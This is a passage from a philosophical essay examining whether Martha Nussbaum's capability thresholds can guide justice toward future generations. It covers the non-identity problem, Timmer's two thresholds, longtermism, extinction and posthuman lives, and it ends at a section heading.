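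The reply that fits Nussbaum best is that thresholds are only a standard of justice. She asks what a society owes its members, and it owes nothing to people who are never born. One person has a justified complaint in the future with ten billion and one people, while nobody does in the future with a single person at 10. The smaller future therefore contains less injustice, but it does not follow that it is better.

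This avoids the absurd conclusion without changing Nussbaum's claims about existing people. But a standard of justice alone is not enough to judge whether the larger future is worth having. We would also need a view about the value of additional lives, which a maximizer already has.

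## What do capability thresholds require us to leave to later generations?

Even without deciding how many people there should be, we can ask what those who live after us can claim. Nussbaum barely discusses this. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she extends her theory to people with disabilities, foreigners and animals, but sets future generations aside because she thinks John Rawls's theory can be extended to them.

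### Rawls's savings principle

For Rawls, how much each generation should save for the next depends on its society's stage of development, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains. While a society is too poor to support just institutions, each generation has to save so that later ones can have them. Once those institutions are secure, justice no longer requires additional saving, but each generation has to maintain them and pass on at least the equivalent of what it received.

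Rawls derives this from the original position, an imagined agreement in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. In this version, they all belong to the same generation but don't know which one. They have to choose a savings principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed. Choosing to save nothing would therefore mean accepting that their ancestors had saved nothing.

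The philosopher Krushil Watene argued in 2013 that it is unclear whether Nussbaum can accept this solution, because the two theories differ so much. Rawls wants just institutions to last, while Nussbaum asks whether each person is above every threshold. A country could keep its courts and parliament working while its last forests disappeared, which would matter to Nussbaum because her list includes living in relation to animals and plants. Rawls also sees justice as holding between people who can cooperate for mutual benefit, and we cannot do that with people born in three hundred years. Sacco, who defends Nussbaum's approach to future generations, thinks Nussbaum would lose an advantage by borrowing from Rawls, since in her theory people's claims do not depend on what they can do for us.

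Watene also argues that future people raise problems for parts of Nussbaum's theory, including the capability for bodily integrity, the threshold of dignity and the theory's deliberate incompleteness. Bodily integrity includes choice in reproduction, but the number of children people have affects how much is left for each. If the living use up resources to reach the threshold, their descendants may be unable to reach it. Nussbaum also does not say what to do with resources once everyone alive has enough, including how much to save for later generations.

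### The non-identity problem

It is hard to explain how leaving later people too little could wrong them, because the choice of how much to leave also affects who will exist. Derek Parfit imagined a community choosing between depleting its resources and conserving them. Depletion would make life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. But the choice would also affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange program may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist without it. None of the people alive a few centuries after the community chose depletion would have existed if it had chosen conservation.

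Suppose, as before, that 10 is enough, and that people three centuries from now live at 6 under Depletion, while different people live at 30 under Conservation. We usually think an act harms someone if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The people at 6 would not have existed under Conservation, and their lives are worth living. On this understanding, Depletion has not harmed them, which is known as the non-identity problem.

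Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, respond with a different understanding of harm. It works as follows.

1. Choose a level of well-being to which people are entitled whenever they live.
2. Consider the people who will actually exist if we adopt a policy, and ask whether the policy causes any of them to be below that level.
3. If it does, the policy harms them, even if they would not otherwise have existed.

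The people at 6 are four points below what they are entitled to, so Depletion harms them. We don't have to compare their lives with never having existed, a comparison Meyer and Roser think makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an agent who cannot avoid leaving someone below the threshold causes harm in this sense only if they fail to minimize the harm. So if the best available policy leaves people at 8, choosing it harms nobody.

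People can have a complaint about an act without wishing it undone. This is a reply to the objection that the people at 6 would happily waive their right to a better start, since they would otherwise not have existed. If a landlord illegally evicts a tenant, she may meet her husband in her next building and be glad she moved, but the landlord still wronged her. The comparison is imperfect because she could have existed without the eviction, while the people at 6 could not have existed without Depletion. If we think this difference matters, we will probably reject the threshold account of harm as well. But if we think people can be entitled to something that nobody was ever in a position to give them, the account lets Nussbaum say that Depletion harms the people at 6.

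### What we owe to people who will have enough

Suppose Depletion leaves later people at 12 and Conservation leaves different people at 90. Nobody is below the threshold, so Depletion harms nobody, although later generations lose most of what they could have had.

Meyer and Roser accept the equivalent result for a single child. A woman has a disease that would give any child she conceives now a slight handicap, though the child would still be well above the threshold. If she first had a three-month treatment, she could conceive a healthy child, but it would be a different child. They think she doesn't owe it to the first child to wait. She may still have reasons to wait, and even an obligation, based on her own interests, her partner's or those of other people.

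For people who already exist, Meyer and Roser keep the usual understanding of harm alongside the threshold one. A thief who takes a convertible from a millionaire's garage clearly harms the millionaire, even though he stays far above any threshold. The combined account counts this theft as harm, but it still doesn't count the people at 12 as harmed, because they are above the threshold and no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

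Parfit thought it should make no difference whether our choices affect who exists. In his example, one medical program tests pregnant women and treats the fetus for a rare condition. Another tests women before they conceive and advises those who carry the condition to wait two months and have treatment. Each program would prevent the same number of handicaps, and we can afford only one. Parfit thought the two programs equally worthwhile. But if the handicap is slight enough to leave the children above the threshold, then on the combined account only cancelling the pregnancy tests does harm, because only those children would have been better off with treatment.

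Meyer and Roser reject closing the gap by raising the threshold to our own level of well-being. Under that standard, if we live at 80, leaving later people at 12 would harm them. They object that a generation at 5 would then owe its successors no more than 5, even if it could save enough to bring them to 10.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another possibility, that some of our duties concerning the future are owed to people in the past and present. Earlier generations left us valuable things, and some of our contemporaries have projects that only later people can continue. If we burned our libraries, we would wrong the people who built them and the scholars still working in them, even if everyone born later had enough. This explains why we should preserve libraries better than it explains why we should conserve copper and oil, which our ancestors found in the ground just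 as we did. It also gives us little reason to leave later people better off than ourselves.

A maximizer can explain this more simply by saying that a future at 90 is better than one at 12, even if it is better for no particular person. Nussbaum could agree, but she could not use her theory to work out how much living people should give up for the better future.

### Sen on sustainability

In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body on environment and development, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet their own. Sen proposes replacing needs with capabilities, so that we preserve people's freedoms today, and expand them where possible, without leaving later people less free than we are. This requires leaving them more than a decent standard of living. If we polluted the air but left our descendants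 rich enough to live comfortably indoors, they might be as well off as we are in other respects, but they would have lost the freedom to breathe clean air outside.

Sustainability also restricts people alive today. Leßmann (2011) observes that it requires us to put up with inconvenience and consume differently, while Sen thinks it essential that people make their own decisions about their lives. Sen recognizes that people can use their freedom for aims other than their own well-being. Looking after later generations could be one such aim, though not enough people may choose it.

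Gutwald, Leßmann and colleagues examined whether Sen's approach can provide a theory of justice between generations and concluded that it cannot, though it covers some aspects of justice within a generation. One reason is that Sen compares the options we have and does not try to describe a fully just society, while Gutwald and colleagues, following Rawls, look for principles that apply to all human beings. The non-identity problem is also a difficulty for Sen, because it implies that depletion does not leave anyone less free than they would otherwise have been.

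Gutwald and colleagues consider two ways around this. Sen could attach the obligation to institutions or groups, whose capabilities do not depend on which individuals belong to them. A fishing community, for example, might be entitled to keep fishing, whoever its members turn out to be. They find this promising, but the idea of a collective capability is complex, and the capabilities approach is fundamentally about individuals. They therefore prefer the second option, a threshold for each person. That would bring Sen closer to Nussbaum than he wants to be, because someone would have to decide now which freedoms people need in three hundred years and how much of each.

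It is easiest to decide what to leave later generations when the threshold covers only basic needs. Meyer and Roser point out that we cannot predict what technologies later people will have or how they will choose to live, so we cannot tell how well off they will be compared with one another. We can be fairly sure that they will need water. *Basic Needs and Sufficiency* therefore defends a theory on which the present generation should enable later ones to meet needs such as drinkable water, food and health care. Our ignorance about how later people will live is a much better reason to adopt a threshold of this kind than to adopt Nussbaum's full list.

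### The environment behind every capability

The political theorist Breena Holland argues that Nussbaum overlooks how much her whole list of capabilities depends on the environment. Nussbaum mentions nature mainly under the capability to live in relation to other species, but people also need functioning ecosystems to eat, stay healthy, play and plan their lives. Holland therefore proposes a "meta-capability", Sustainable Ecological Capacity, which makes the others possible. The environment meets her standard as long as it can sustain the conditions for every person to reach Nussbaum's thresholds.

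Richardson (2018), in *Toward a Capability-Based Account of Intergenerational Justice*, applies Holland's idea to climate change. Some of the connections are obvious, such as the one between fresh water and a life of normal length, but others are less so. In a 2005 petition, the Inuit Circumpolar Conference said that the effects of climate change had undercut the Inuit's traditional way of life and threatened their survival as a distinct society. Richardson sees this as a loss of practical reason, as well as a danger to health and property.

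Holland's argument shows that we have to preserve enough ecological functioning for people to reach the thresholds, but not that we have to preserve any particular river or forest. If a desalination plant replaces a polluted river, people can still drink. Substitutes are much less use to the Inuit, since no government can supply a life on the ice once the ice has gone. But suppose their great-grandchildren grow up in a city, with good schools and a wide choice of careers. They can plan their lives, so they seem to have practical reason. To say that they are still below a threshold, we would have to hold that practical reason includes the chance to live as their ancestors did, and many people lack that chance without seeming to be victims of injustice.

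Holland also proposes "capability ceilings", maximum levels beyond which it would be wrong to protect a freedom that weakens other capabilities. For example, the freedom to pollute can weaken people's capability to live a healthy life in an unspoiled environment. Robeyns's ceiling instead limits what people may own.

Suppose ten billion people can emit 20 billion tonnes of a gas each year without pushing anyone later below a capability threshold. An equal ceiling would be two tonnes per person. If everyone needs one tonne to reach the thresholds, they can all reach them and emit up to one more tonne for other purposes. But if everyone needs three tonnes, the ceiling keeps living people below the thresholds, and raising it pushes later people below them. Cleaner technology might remove the conflict, as Nussbaum would hope, but people may have to choose before they have it.

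Paula Casal's "Conservationist Sufficiency", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, sets a stricter limit. Once everyone has enough, further benefits to humans no longer justify damaging the environment, including harm to nature itself. The limit does not apply while some people have too little. A threshold theorist can use it to say something about the people at 12. On this view, a generation that already has enough does wrong if it depletes its forests for extra comfort, even if everyone born later has enough too.

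### Timmer's two thresholds

Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, proposes a rule for conflicts between generations. It uses a deprivation threshold, at which people are free from deprivation, and a much higher affluence threshold, at which they can live an affluent life that could still get better. His examples set these at 10 and 100, so 10 is now a lower standard than Nussbaum's "enough". Under this rule, freedom from deprivation in one generation has absolute priority over affluence in another. In all other cases, we have to weigh the claims.

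Timmer thinks that giving freedom from deprivation absolute priority in every case would place too heavy a burden on people just above the threshold. But he also objects to using only finite weights, because enough small benefits to affluent people could then outweigh one person's deprivation, as in Crisp's chocolates example.

| Distribution | One person in one generation | Billions of people in another |
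|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 10 |
| K | 9 | 10,000 |
| L | 10 | 100 |

Timmer ranks K above J because billions of people rise from 10 to above 100 in K, and the part of their gain below 100 is large enough to outweigh one person's loss of a point. But he ranks L above K. The billions are affluent in both, so the extra 9,900 points each of them has in K cannot outweigh one person's extra point in L. He accepts that this would hold even if the point only raised someone from 1 to 2.

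This is still a very large loss for one point, but it is easier to accept than the same loss under Crisp's rule, because everyone who bears it remains affluent. The sharp thresholds produce some odd results. For example, a person at 9 has absolute priority over someone at 101 but not over someone at 99. Timmer regards this as unavoidable for any view that gives absolute priority in some cases and not in others.

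A more serious problem arises with three generations. Suppose a point is worth 100 below the deprivation threshold, 10 between the thresholds and 1 above the affluence threshold.

| Future | One person today | A thousand people in 100 years | A million people in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Y | 9 | 51 | 100 |
| Z | 9 | 50 | 101 |

Y is better than X, because a thousand points between the thresholds are worth 10,000 and the point lost today is worth 100. Z is better than Y, because a million points above the affluence threshold are worth a million. But X is better than Z, because Z makes people more affluent but leaves someone deprived. The ranking is circular, as Benbaji's was. Other weights would produce the same result with different numbers of people, as long as enough gains above the affluence threshold can outweigh a loss between the thresholds. Timmer cannot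 easily deny that they can, because he rejects absolute priority for people just below affluence.

If we first used absolute priority to eliminate options and then weighed the rest, we would reject Z in favor of X, then choose Y over X. The person today is at 9 in both Y and Z, so we would have denied a million people a point each for the sake of someone who ends up deprived anyway.

### When the living and the unborn both have claims

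Sacco admits that Nussbaum's approach gives little guidance when our rights and well-being conflict with those of the unborn. Timmer's rule gives some guidance, at least when only two generations are involved.

| What the living would lose | What later people would lose | Timmer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Affluence | Freedom from deprivation | Protect later people |
| Freedom from deprivation | Affluence | Protect the living |
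| Well-being between the thresholds | Freedom from deprivation | Weigh the claims |
| Freedom from deprivation | Freedom from deprivation | Weigh the claims |
| Affluence | Affluence | Weigh the claims |

The first two rows give useful verdicts, though few threshold theorists would have doubted either. Rich people today must not keep their luxuries if this would leave later people without clean water, and nobody may keep today's poor in poverty to enrich future people who would be rich anyway.

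The case of the three tonnes is harder. If poor people today need fuel to escape deprivation, and burning it will cause deprivation later, absolute priority does not help because both groups can claim it. Timmer leaves open how to weigh their claims. We could give extra weight to whoever is below a threshold, aim for equality, or add up well-being. These approaches can give different answers, so Sacco's problem remains unsolved in the most urgent cases.

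Nussbaum would also have difficulty with how the rule treats political rights. People who have food and shelter but no say in politics may be above Timmer's deprivation threshold, depending on where it lies. If they are, the rule gives their political rights no absolute priority, even over other people's affluence. Timmer allows the rule to measure capabilities instead of well-being, but he does not say how to classify someone who is deprived in one capability and affluent in the other nine.

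The rule can also demand a great deal of people who are neither deprived nor affluent. Timmer acknowledges that a generation might have to keep saving for people who will already be above the affluence threshold until its own members fall to the deprivation threshold. With the weights above, a living person who falls from 40 to 10 loses 30 points worth 10 each, or 300 in total. If that loss would give 301 affluent future people one point each, the living person would have to accept it.

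## Do thresholds defeat the longtermist argument from large numbers?

If trillions of people will live after us, small benefits to each of them can add up to more than anything we could do for people alive today. In *The Threat of Longtermism*, Hicks and Janus (2023) propose replacing this reasoning with Nussbaum's approach. They argue that nobody can know what future people will need, that Nussbaum's approach is about people alive today, and that longtermism would sacrifice those people for the future.

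### The case for Nussbaum against longtermism

Hicks and Janus support their claim about future needs with the old worry that the world would run out of coal, which no longer mattered once people turned to other fuels. Similarly, a freight tunnel dug today may be useless in a century. But coal and tunnels are means of meeting needs. Someone in 1890 could have known that people in 2020 would need to keep warm without knowing how they would heat their homes. Nussbaum's list consists mostly of needs that can be predicted in this way.

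Hicks and Janus also predict that continued carbon emissions will cause floods, drought and famine, and they object to the emissions partly for the sake of later generations. They could not make this objection if future needs were unknowable.

Hicks and Janus say that Nussbaum's approach would not require living people to sacrifice their well-being for future generations. Nussbaum wrote mainly about the living, but her argument from dignity does not depend on when a person is born. A girl who cannot learn to read in 2300 lacks what dignity requires just as much as a girl who cannot learn to read now. Hicks and Janus call it undeniable that future generations matter morally, so they need some other reason to favour the living.

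Hicks and Janus base governments' duties on John Locke's social contract, in which citizens consent to be ruled and pay taxes, and the government protects their interests in return. The same reasoning would excuse a rich country from protecting foreigners, though Hicks and Janus want rich countries to stop harming poor ones through climate change.

Hicks and Janus's worry about sacrifice is more serious. They compare longtermism to Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger promises to repay his victim ever larger sums, until the victim hands over his wallet for a minuscule chance of an enormous return. Some longtermist arguments have this form. But longtermists usually claim only that some options are better, not that we must pursue them by any means. Hicks and Janus accept that not all longtermists make the mistakes they describe.

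Protecting the long-term future does not always require sacrificing the interests of people alive today. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley on measures against extinction and similar catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue that most of the measures longtermists favour would be competitive by the cost-benefit standards of rich countries, even if we counted only people alive today. Conflicts arise when longtermists want to go further than those standards justify.

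### A hundred thousand people in expectation

Longtermists want more good lives to exist, and they want the people who will exist anyway to live well. A threshold standard weakens the case for creating more good lives, but not the case for preventing deprivation among people who will exist, because a person who never exists does not fall below the threshold.

Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that we should expect 10¹⁴ future people if humanity stays on Earth, which is lower than the 10¹⁶ that Greaves and Tarsney use. Suppose a policy reduces each of these 10¹⁴ people's chance of falling below the threshold by one in a billion. The expected number of people it spares is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 100,000. If the reduction is one in a million, the expected number is 100 million.

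We can reach these figures without assuming that extra lives are good or that gains above the threshold matter. We can also use them despite the non-identity problem if we accept that causing someone to be below the threshold harms them.

The figures depend on how long humanity lasts. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the annual risk of extinction is high enough that we should mainly consider the next few thousand years. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, 375 billion people will live in the next 3,000 years, and reducing a risk to them by one in a billion spares only 375 of them on average. Nobody can measure such a small effect on people so far in the future, so the calculation gives us no reason to believe that any particular policy has it.

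In one respect, thresholds give us more reason to worry about the distant future. Schmidt and Barrett mention the economist Bryan Caplan's concern that surveillance and life extension might let dictators stay in power for a very long time. If everyone under such a regime were rich and content, someone who maximizes well-being might rank that future highly, but Nussbaum could not, because 10¹⁴ people would have no say in politics and their wealth would not make up for it.

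Thresholds also fail to protect living people from the kind of sacrifice Hicks and Janus fear. Suppose the threshold is 10, and that all eight billion living people and all 10¹⁴ later people are at 6. We can raise every living person to 10 for certain, which removes 32 billion points of shortfall. Or we can take a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising every later person to 10, which removes 400 billion points in expectation. To minimize the total expected shortfall, we should take the chance and leave everyone alive today deprived. The second option remains better until its chance of success falls to one in 12,500.

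Nussbaum could refuse to add up shortfalls across people. Schmidt and Barrett describe views of this kind, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which a larger harm to one person matters more than any number of smaller harms to others. If we gamble, each living person loses four points for certain, whereas if we don't, each later person loses a one-in-a-thousand chance of four points, worth 0.004 points. Each living person therefore has a much stronger claim than any later person.

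This fits Nussbaum's idea that each person is an end, and it defeats the argument from large numbers. But it also dismisses the 100,000 people in the earlier calculation, because each future person's risk would fall by only one in a billion. If the risks are independent, about 100,000 people who could have been spared will almost certainly be deprived. It is hard to believe that their deprivation matters less because we cannot tell in advance who they will be.

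### What a threshold standard says about extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause pain or death to people already alive, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that Scanlon's contractualism can accept only the last two. On that theory, an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can reject a principle only for reasons of their own.

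Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote her main argument, which is that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account. She argues that if we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person will never exist and so cannot bear any burden.

Nussbaum's entitlements also belong to individuals, so her standard leads to a similar result. A catastrophe that killed everyone would deprive most of the eight billion people alive today of a life of normal length, and all of them of everything else on Nussbaum's list. Reducing its probability by one in a million would save 8,000 of them in expectation. A maximizer would also count the additional people who would live in the future, 100 million in expectation. The threshold standard still gives us good reason to prevent extinction, but it makes the stakes roughly 12,500 times smaller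 than they are for a maximizer.

The difference is clearest if we compare a catastrophe that kills everyone with one that kills 99 percent of people. If we count only people alive at the time, extinction is worse by 80 million deaths. For a maximizer it is much worse still, because the survivors could have 10¹⁴ descendants. Under a rule that gives shortfalls absolute priority, extinction could even be better, which is the empty-future problem again.

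If everyone freely decided to have no children, the resulting extinction might not deprive anyone alive of anything. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that it would still wrong our forebears, because it would make the great sacrifices many of them made for posterity less worthwhile. A threshold theorist could count this wrong, because our forebears really existed. But it is not clear which capability they would lose, and the wrong would not grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived.

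Another possible addition is the value of humanity as a whole, which Johann Frick uses to explain why extinction would be wrong. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how we should prevent extinction then depends on what we mean by humanity and what we value about humans. Nussbaum's list does not specify either, because it concerns what each person can do and be.

Beard and Kaczmarek would instead give weight to the interests of possible people. They draw on a late paper in which Derek Parfit argued that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. A person with a good life would be glad to have it, so if we don't create them, we fail to give them a benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people's interests include receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. Most of us already think the misery of a possible person's life is a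 reason not to create them, even though they would not exist if we acted on it.

If this is right, 10¹⁴ possible people have claims on us, and the argument from large numbers applies to extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek say that these claims need not be equivalent to those of existing people. But Nussbaum would have to decide how much possible people's claims weigh, and her theory gives her no way to do so, because it defines what people need for a dignified life, not whether anyone is entitled to a life in the first place.

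### Tiny chances of having too little

Absolute priority becomes even harder to accept when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we can raise ten billion people from 50 to 90, but doing so adds a one-in-a-trillion chance that one person at 10 will fall to 9. The expected shortfall rises by a trillionth of a point. If preventing any increase in expected shortfall takes absolute priority, we must leave the ten billion at 50.

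Risk also strengthens Stein's objection about insatiable entitlements. Once risk counts, healthy people have claims too, because almost everything we do slightly changes somebody's chance of falling ill or having an accident. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2010) argues that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents would use up all of a society's discretionary spending.

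Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with absolute priorities risk being absurdly demanding, irrelevant to our decisions, or paradoxical. We could make such a theory less demanding by giving priority only to people who are certain to fall below the threshold, but we are hardly ever certain, so the priority would rarely apply.

We could also ignore chances of deprivation below some level, such as one in a million. But if two factories would each expose the same person to a 0.6-in-a-million chance, this rule would permit building either one and forbid building both, because together they create a chance of about 1.2 in a million.

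Ignoring chances below one in a million becomes a much worse problem over the long term. If 10¹⁴ people each face a chance just under that cutoff of falling below a capability threshold, we should expect nearly 100 million of them to do so, and we would be ignoring all of them. We could instead apply the cutoff to the chance that anyone at all falls below the threshold, but in such a large population that chance is almost always close to 1. A cutoff could also remove the longtermist case for preventing deprivation, because a policy with a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a permanent dictatorship would count for nothing.

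Finite weights avoid these difficulties. If a point below the threshold counts 1,000 times as much as a point above it, a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a point is negligible next to a gain of 40 points for ten billion people. But suppose we can give one extra point to each of 10¹⁴ later people who already have enough, by reducing all eight billion living people from 10 points to 0. The living lose 80 billion points, worth 8 × 10¹³ after weighting, and the later people gain 10¹⁴. This weighting therefore implies that we should make everyone alive today destitute to give comfortable people a tiny benefit each. A weight of 10,000 would prevent this, but not if there were 10¹⁶ later people.

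Timmer (2022) combines the two approaches. He gives weighted priority to benefits just above and just below each of several thresholds, and keeps absolute priority for people below the lowest threshold. Like his later rule for generations, this protects deprived people from losing out to the very affluent. But a one-in-a-trillion chance that one person becomes deprived would still outweigh any benefit to the affluent.

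*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) disputes the view that risk is fatal to theories with absolute priorities, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. To apply such a theory to the distant future, we would still need to decide whether "a small chance" means one person's chance of falling below a threshold or the chance that anyone does.

### Wilkinson's impossibility results

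Many critics think longtermism is false on moral grounds, whatever the facts about the future. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, examines what they must give up to hold this view. They must deny In-Principle Longtermism, the claim that in at least one possible case, an option with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of improving the distant future is better than an option that is certain to benefit everyone alive. Wilkinson assumes that improving the future also changes who will live in it.

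A rule that minimizes expected shortfalls can favour a small chance of helping many later people over a certain benefit to the living. Suppose the threshold is 10, the living are at 20, and a thousand later people will be at 6. We can either raise the living to 30 for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance that a thousand different people will live later at 12 instead. The expected shortfall is 4,000 points if we benefit the living and 3,996 if we take the chance, so the rule favours the chance. Anyone who counts later people's shortfalls in this way has accepted the principle behind longtermism.

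The rule departs from longtermism when later people will have enough anyway. Suppose Ada is alive now and two people will be born later. In one outcome, Ada is at 90 and the later people, Ben and Cal, are both at 12. In the other, Ada is at 12 and the later people, Dee and Eve, are both at 90. Wilkinson's simplest argument that the second outcome is better works as follows.

1. It doesn't matter which people are at which level (Anonymity). So the second outcome is exactly as good as one with Ada and Ben at 90 and Cal at 12.
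2. The rearranged outcome contains the same people as the first, and Ben rises from 12 to 90 while nobody loses. So it is better than the first (Same-Person Pareto).
3. If one outcome is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third (transitivity). So the outcome with Dee and Eve is better than the one with Ben and Cal.

Critics might reject Anonymity, so Wilkinson also gives an argument without it, assuming only that we can compare any two outcomes with the same number of people (Same-Number Comparability). He adds a third outcome, chosen so that any two of the three have exactly one person in common, who is in Ada's position. If benefiting the later people is never better, the first outcome is at least as good as the second, the second as the third, and the third as the first, so all three are equally good. But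 by the Pareto principle, raising another person from 12 to 90 in one of these outcomes makes it better. That outcome is then better than one of the others, which contradicts the claim that benefiting the later people is never better.

Minimizing shortfalls blocks the two arguments by rejecting the Pareto principle, which both rely on. Nobody is below the threshold of 10, so raising Ben from 12 to 90 makes no difference on this view. Wilkinson rightly finds the principle very hard to deny, since denying it means that giving one person an enormous benefit, without making anyone worse off, does not make an outcome better. Nussbaum could say that the benefit makes the outcome better without making it more just. But Wilkinson defines longtermism as a claim about what is better, so she would no longer be denying longtermism.

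The two-step rule from Bossert and colleagues keeps the Pareto principle. Nobody in the example falls short, so the second step decides the ranking and places the outcome with Dee and Eve higher. The table compares the rule with two other versions of the standard. In both cases, the improvement leaves a smaller number of living people worse off, though they have enough either way.

| Version | Is it better to have later people at 12 instead of 6? | At 90 instead of 12? | Which condition does it give up? |
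|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize shortfalls and ignore everything above the threshold | Yes | No | Same-Person Pareto |
| Bossert and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None of these |
| Count only people who exist in both outcomes | No | No | Anonymity, and either transitivity or Same-Number Comparability |

Only the last version rejects longtermism as firmly as Hicks and Janus want, and that is because it doesn't count people whose existence depends on our choice, not because of the threshold.

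Wilkinson extends his results to risky choices by taking a guaranteed improvement to the future and repeatedly making it slightly less likely but much larger, until its probability is one in a thousand. A critic can block this sequence only by accepting what Wilkinson calls Timidity, which means turning down arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny additional risk. Absolute priority implies Timidity about gains above the threshold. If failure would leave everyone at 9, no improvement on 12 can justify even a slightly higher chance of failure. Some caution is reasonable when failure means deprivation, but unlimited caution is hard to defend.

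In the case of extinction, Wilkinson adds the condition that including one extra, extremely well-off person does not turn an improvement into a change for the worse. Both threshold rules in the table are compatible with this condition, because the extra person has no shortfall. But a real future with 10¹⁴ people would also contain people who fall below the threshold. A threshold theorist can therefore accept Wilkinson's condition and still deny that we should try to bring about such a future.

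### Justice and long-term institutions

Schmidt and Barrett ask what longtermism means for institutions. They define institutional longtermism as the view that we should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when evaluating institutions. This focus on institutions fits Nussbaum's approach better than advice to individual donors does, because she is mainly concerned with what governments should secure. A government is also more likely than a single donor to make a difference, so its decisions depend less on tiny probabilities.

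We usually owe justice to particular people. Schmidt and Barrett observe that these can include future people who would be below a threshold, but that it is hard to see how they could include people who will never exist. Such duties therefore support the longtermist concern with future deprivation, but not the concern with extinction.

We may also have a duty to promote justice that we don't owe to anyone in particular. If we could end injustice in a distant country by pressing a button, it seems we should, even if we had no special obligations to the people there. But most of the injustice we could prevent may be in the distant future, where most people will live. Extinction would completely fulfil a duty to prevent injustice, while if our duty is to create as much justice as possible, we should want more people, though nobody thinks a large country is more just than a small one just because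 it has more people. Schmidt and Barrett leave this problem open.

One argument, adapted from Greaves and MacAskill, is that very high stakes largely outweigh considerations such as justice. On this view, if institutions affect trillions of future lives, we should choose them mainly for their results, even if this violates some people's entitlements. A threshold theorist can reply that the stakes are lower than they seem, because benefits above the threshold and lives that never begin do not count. But this reply does not work when the danger is mass deprivation, as it would be under a lasting dictatorship.

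In practice, the conflict may be smaller. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that states which protect human rights and guarantee a decent economic minimum may also be better at dealing with long-term problems, while unjust institutions tend to block their own reform. They admit that this is speculative, but cite one attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, which found a strong positive correlation between democracy and solidarity with later generations. The correlation does not show that democracy is the cause, since democracies also tend to be richer, and rich countries can more easily afford to plan ahead.

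## Can a list drawn from human life apply to posthumans?

The argument from large numbers counts 10¹⁴ future people as though they will be much like us. Over the long period in which they would live, some may change their own bodies and minds. Nussbaum drew her list from human life, so it may not describe what people need if they live for a thousand years or have emotions that we lack.

### The species norm

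Nussbaum comes closest to this question in *Frontiers of Justice*, where she writes about disabled people and animals. She thinks social contract theories exclude both from the scope of justice, and she wants to include them, as Silvers and Stein explain in *Disability and the Social Contract*.

A theory that covers animals cannot apply the human list to every creature, because some items on it, such as a free press, are of no use to a dog. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2018), Nussbaum recognizes many types of animal dignity, each with its own needs. Her species norm bases our obligations to a creature on the form of life typical of its kind, so a bear in a small cage lacks something it is entitled to even if its keepers feed it well.

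The norm also bears on what we owe to Sesha Kittay, whose intellectual disability keeps her from reaching every threshold. A chimpanzee with similar mental abilities can live a full life among other chimpanzees, but Sesha has to live among humans, and she cannot meet the demands of human life without help. If entitlements depended only on an individual's abilities, we would owe them both the same. Nussbaum thinks we owe Sesha the capabilities of a human life, as far as she can have them, and that if a treatment could bring her up to the thresholds, society should provide it.

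We have to decide which parts of a typical life matter, because being common does not make something an entitlement. War, for example, is common among humans. Crooked Timber's *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006) quotes Nussbaum's warning that we cannot "simply read off norms from the way nature actually is". With posthumans, we would have to make this decision without a long record of how they live.

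### Odysseus and Calypso

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus eternal life and youth, but he chooses to make a dangerous voyage home to a wife who will grow old. Burton recounts the episode in *Odysseus, Calypso, and the Philosophy of Immortality*, and Nussbaum discusses Odysseus's choice in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in her 1990 collection *Love's Knowledge*.

Nussbaum thinks Odysseus's choice to refuse immortality makes sense because many things we value depend on human limits. Courage means risking death or serious harm for something that matters, so a being that cannot be harmed cannot be brave. Parents' love for a child would be very different if nothing bad could ever happen to the child. Athletics would lose much of its point for beings whose bodies had no limits to struggle against.

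Nussbaum still thinks it reasonable to fight limits such as hunger and disease, even if a life with no needs at all would lack much that we value. A review essay, *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003), describes her idea of transcendence as internal, always rooted in the human context. In 2008 she wrote that prolonging life is "a very good thing" until it becomes nothing like a human life, or until the person freely chooses not to go on. Goldin (2026) quotes the passage in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*.

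The argument about Odysseus therefore counts against becoming a god, but hardly against living to 500. A person with centuries ahead of her can still die in a fire, and she risks more than we would by running into a burning house to save someone.

### Flourishing as more than human

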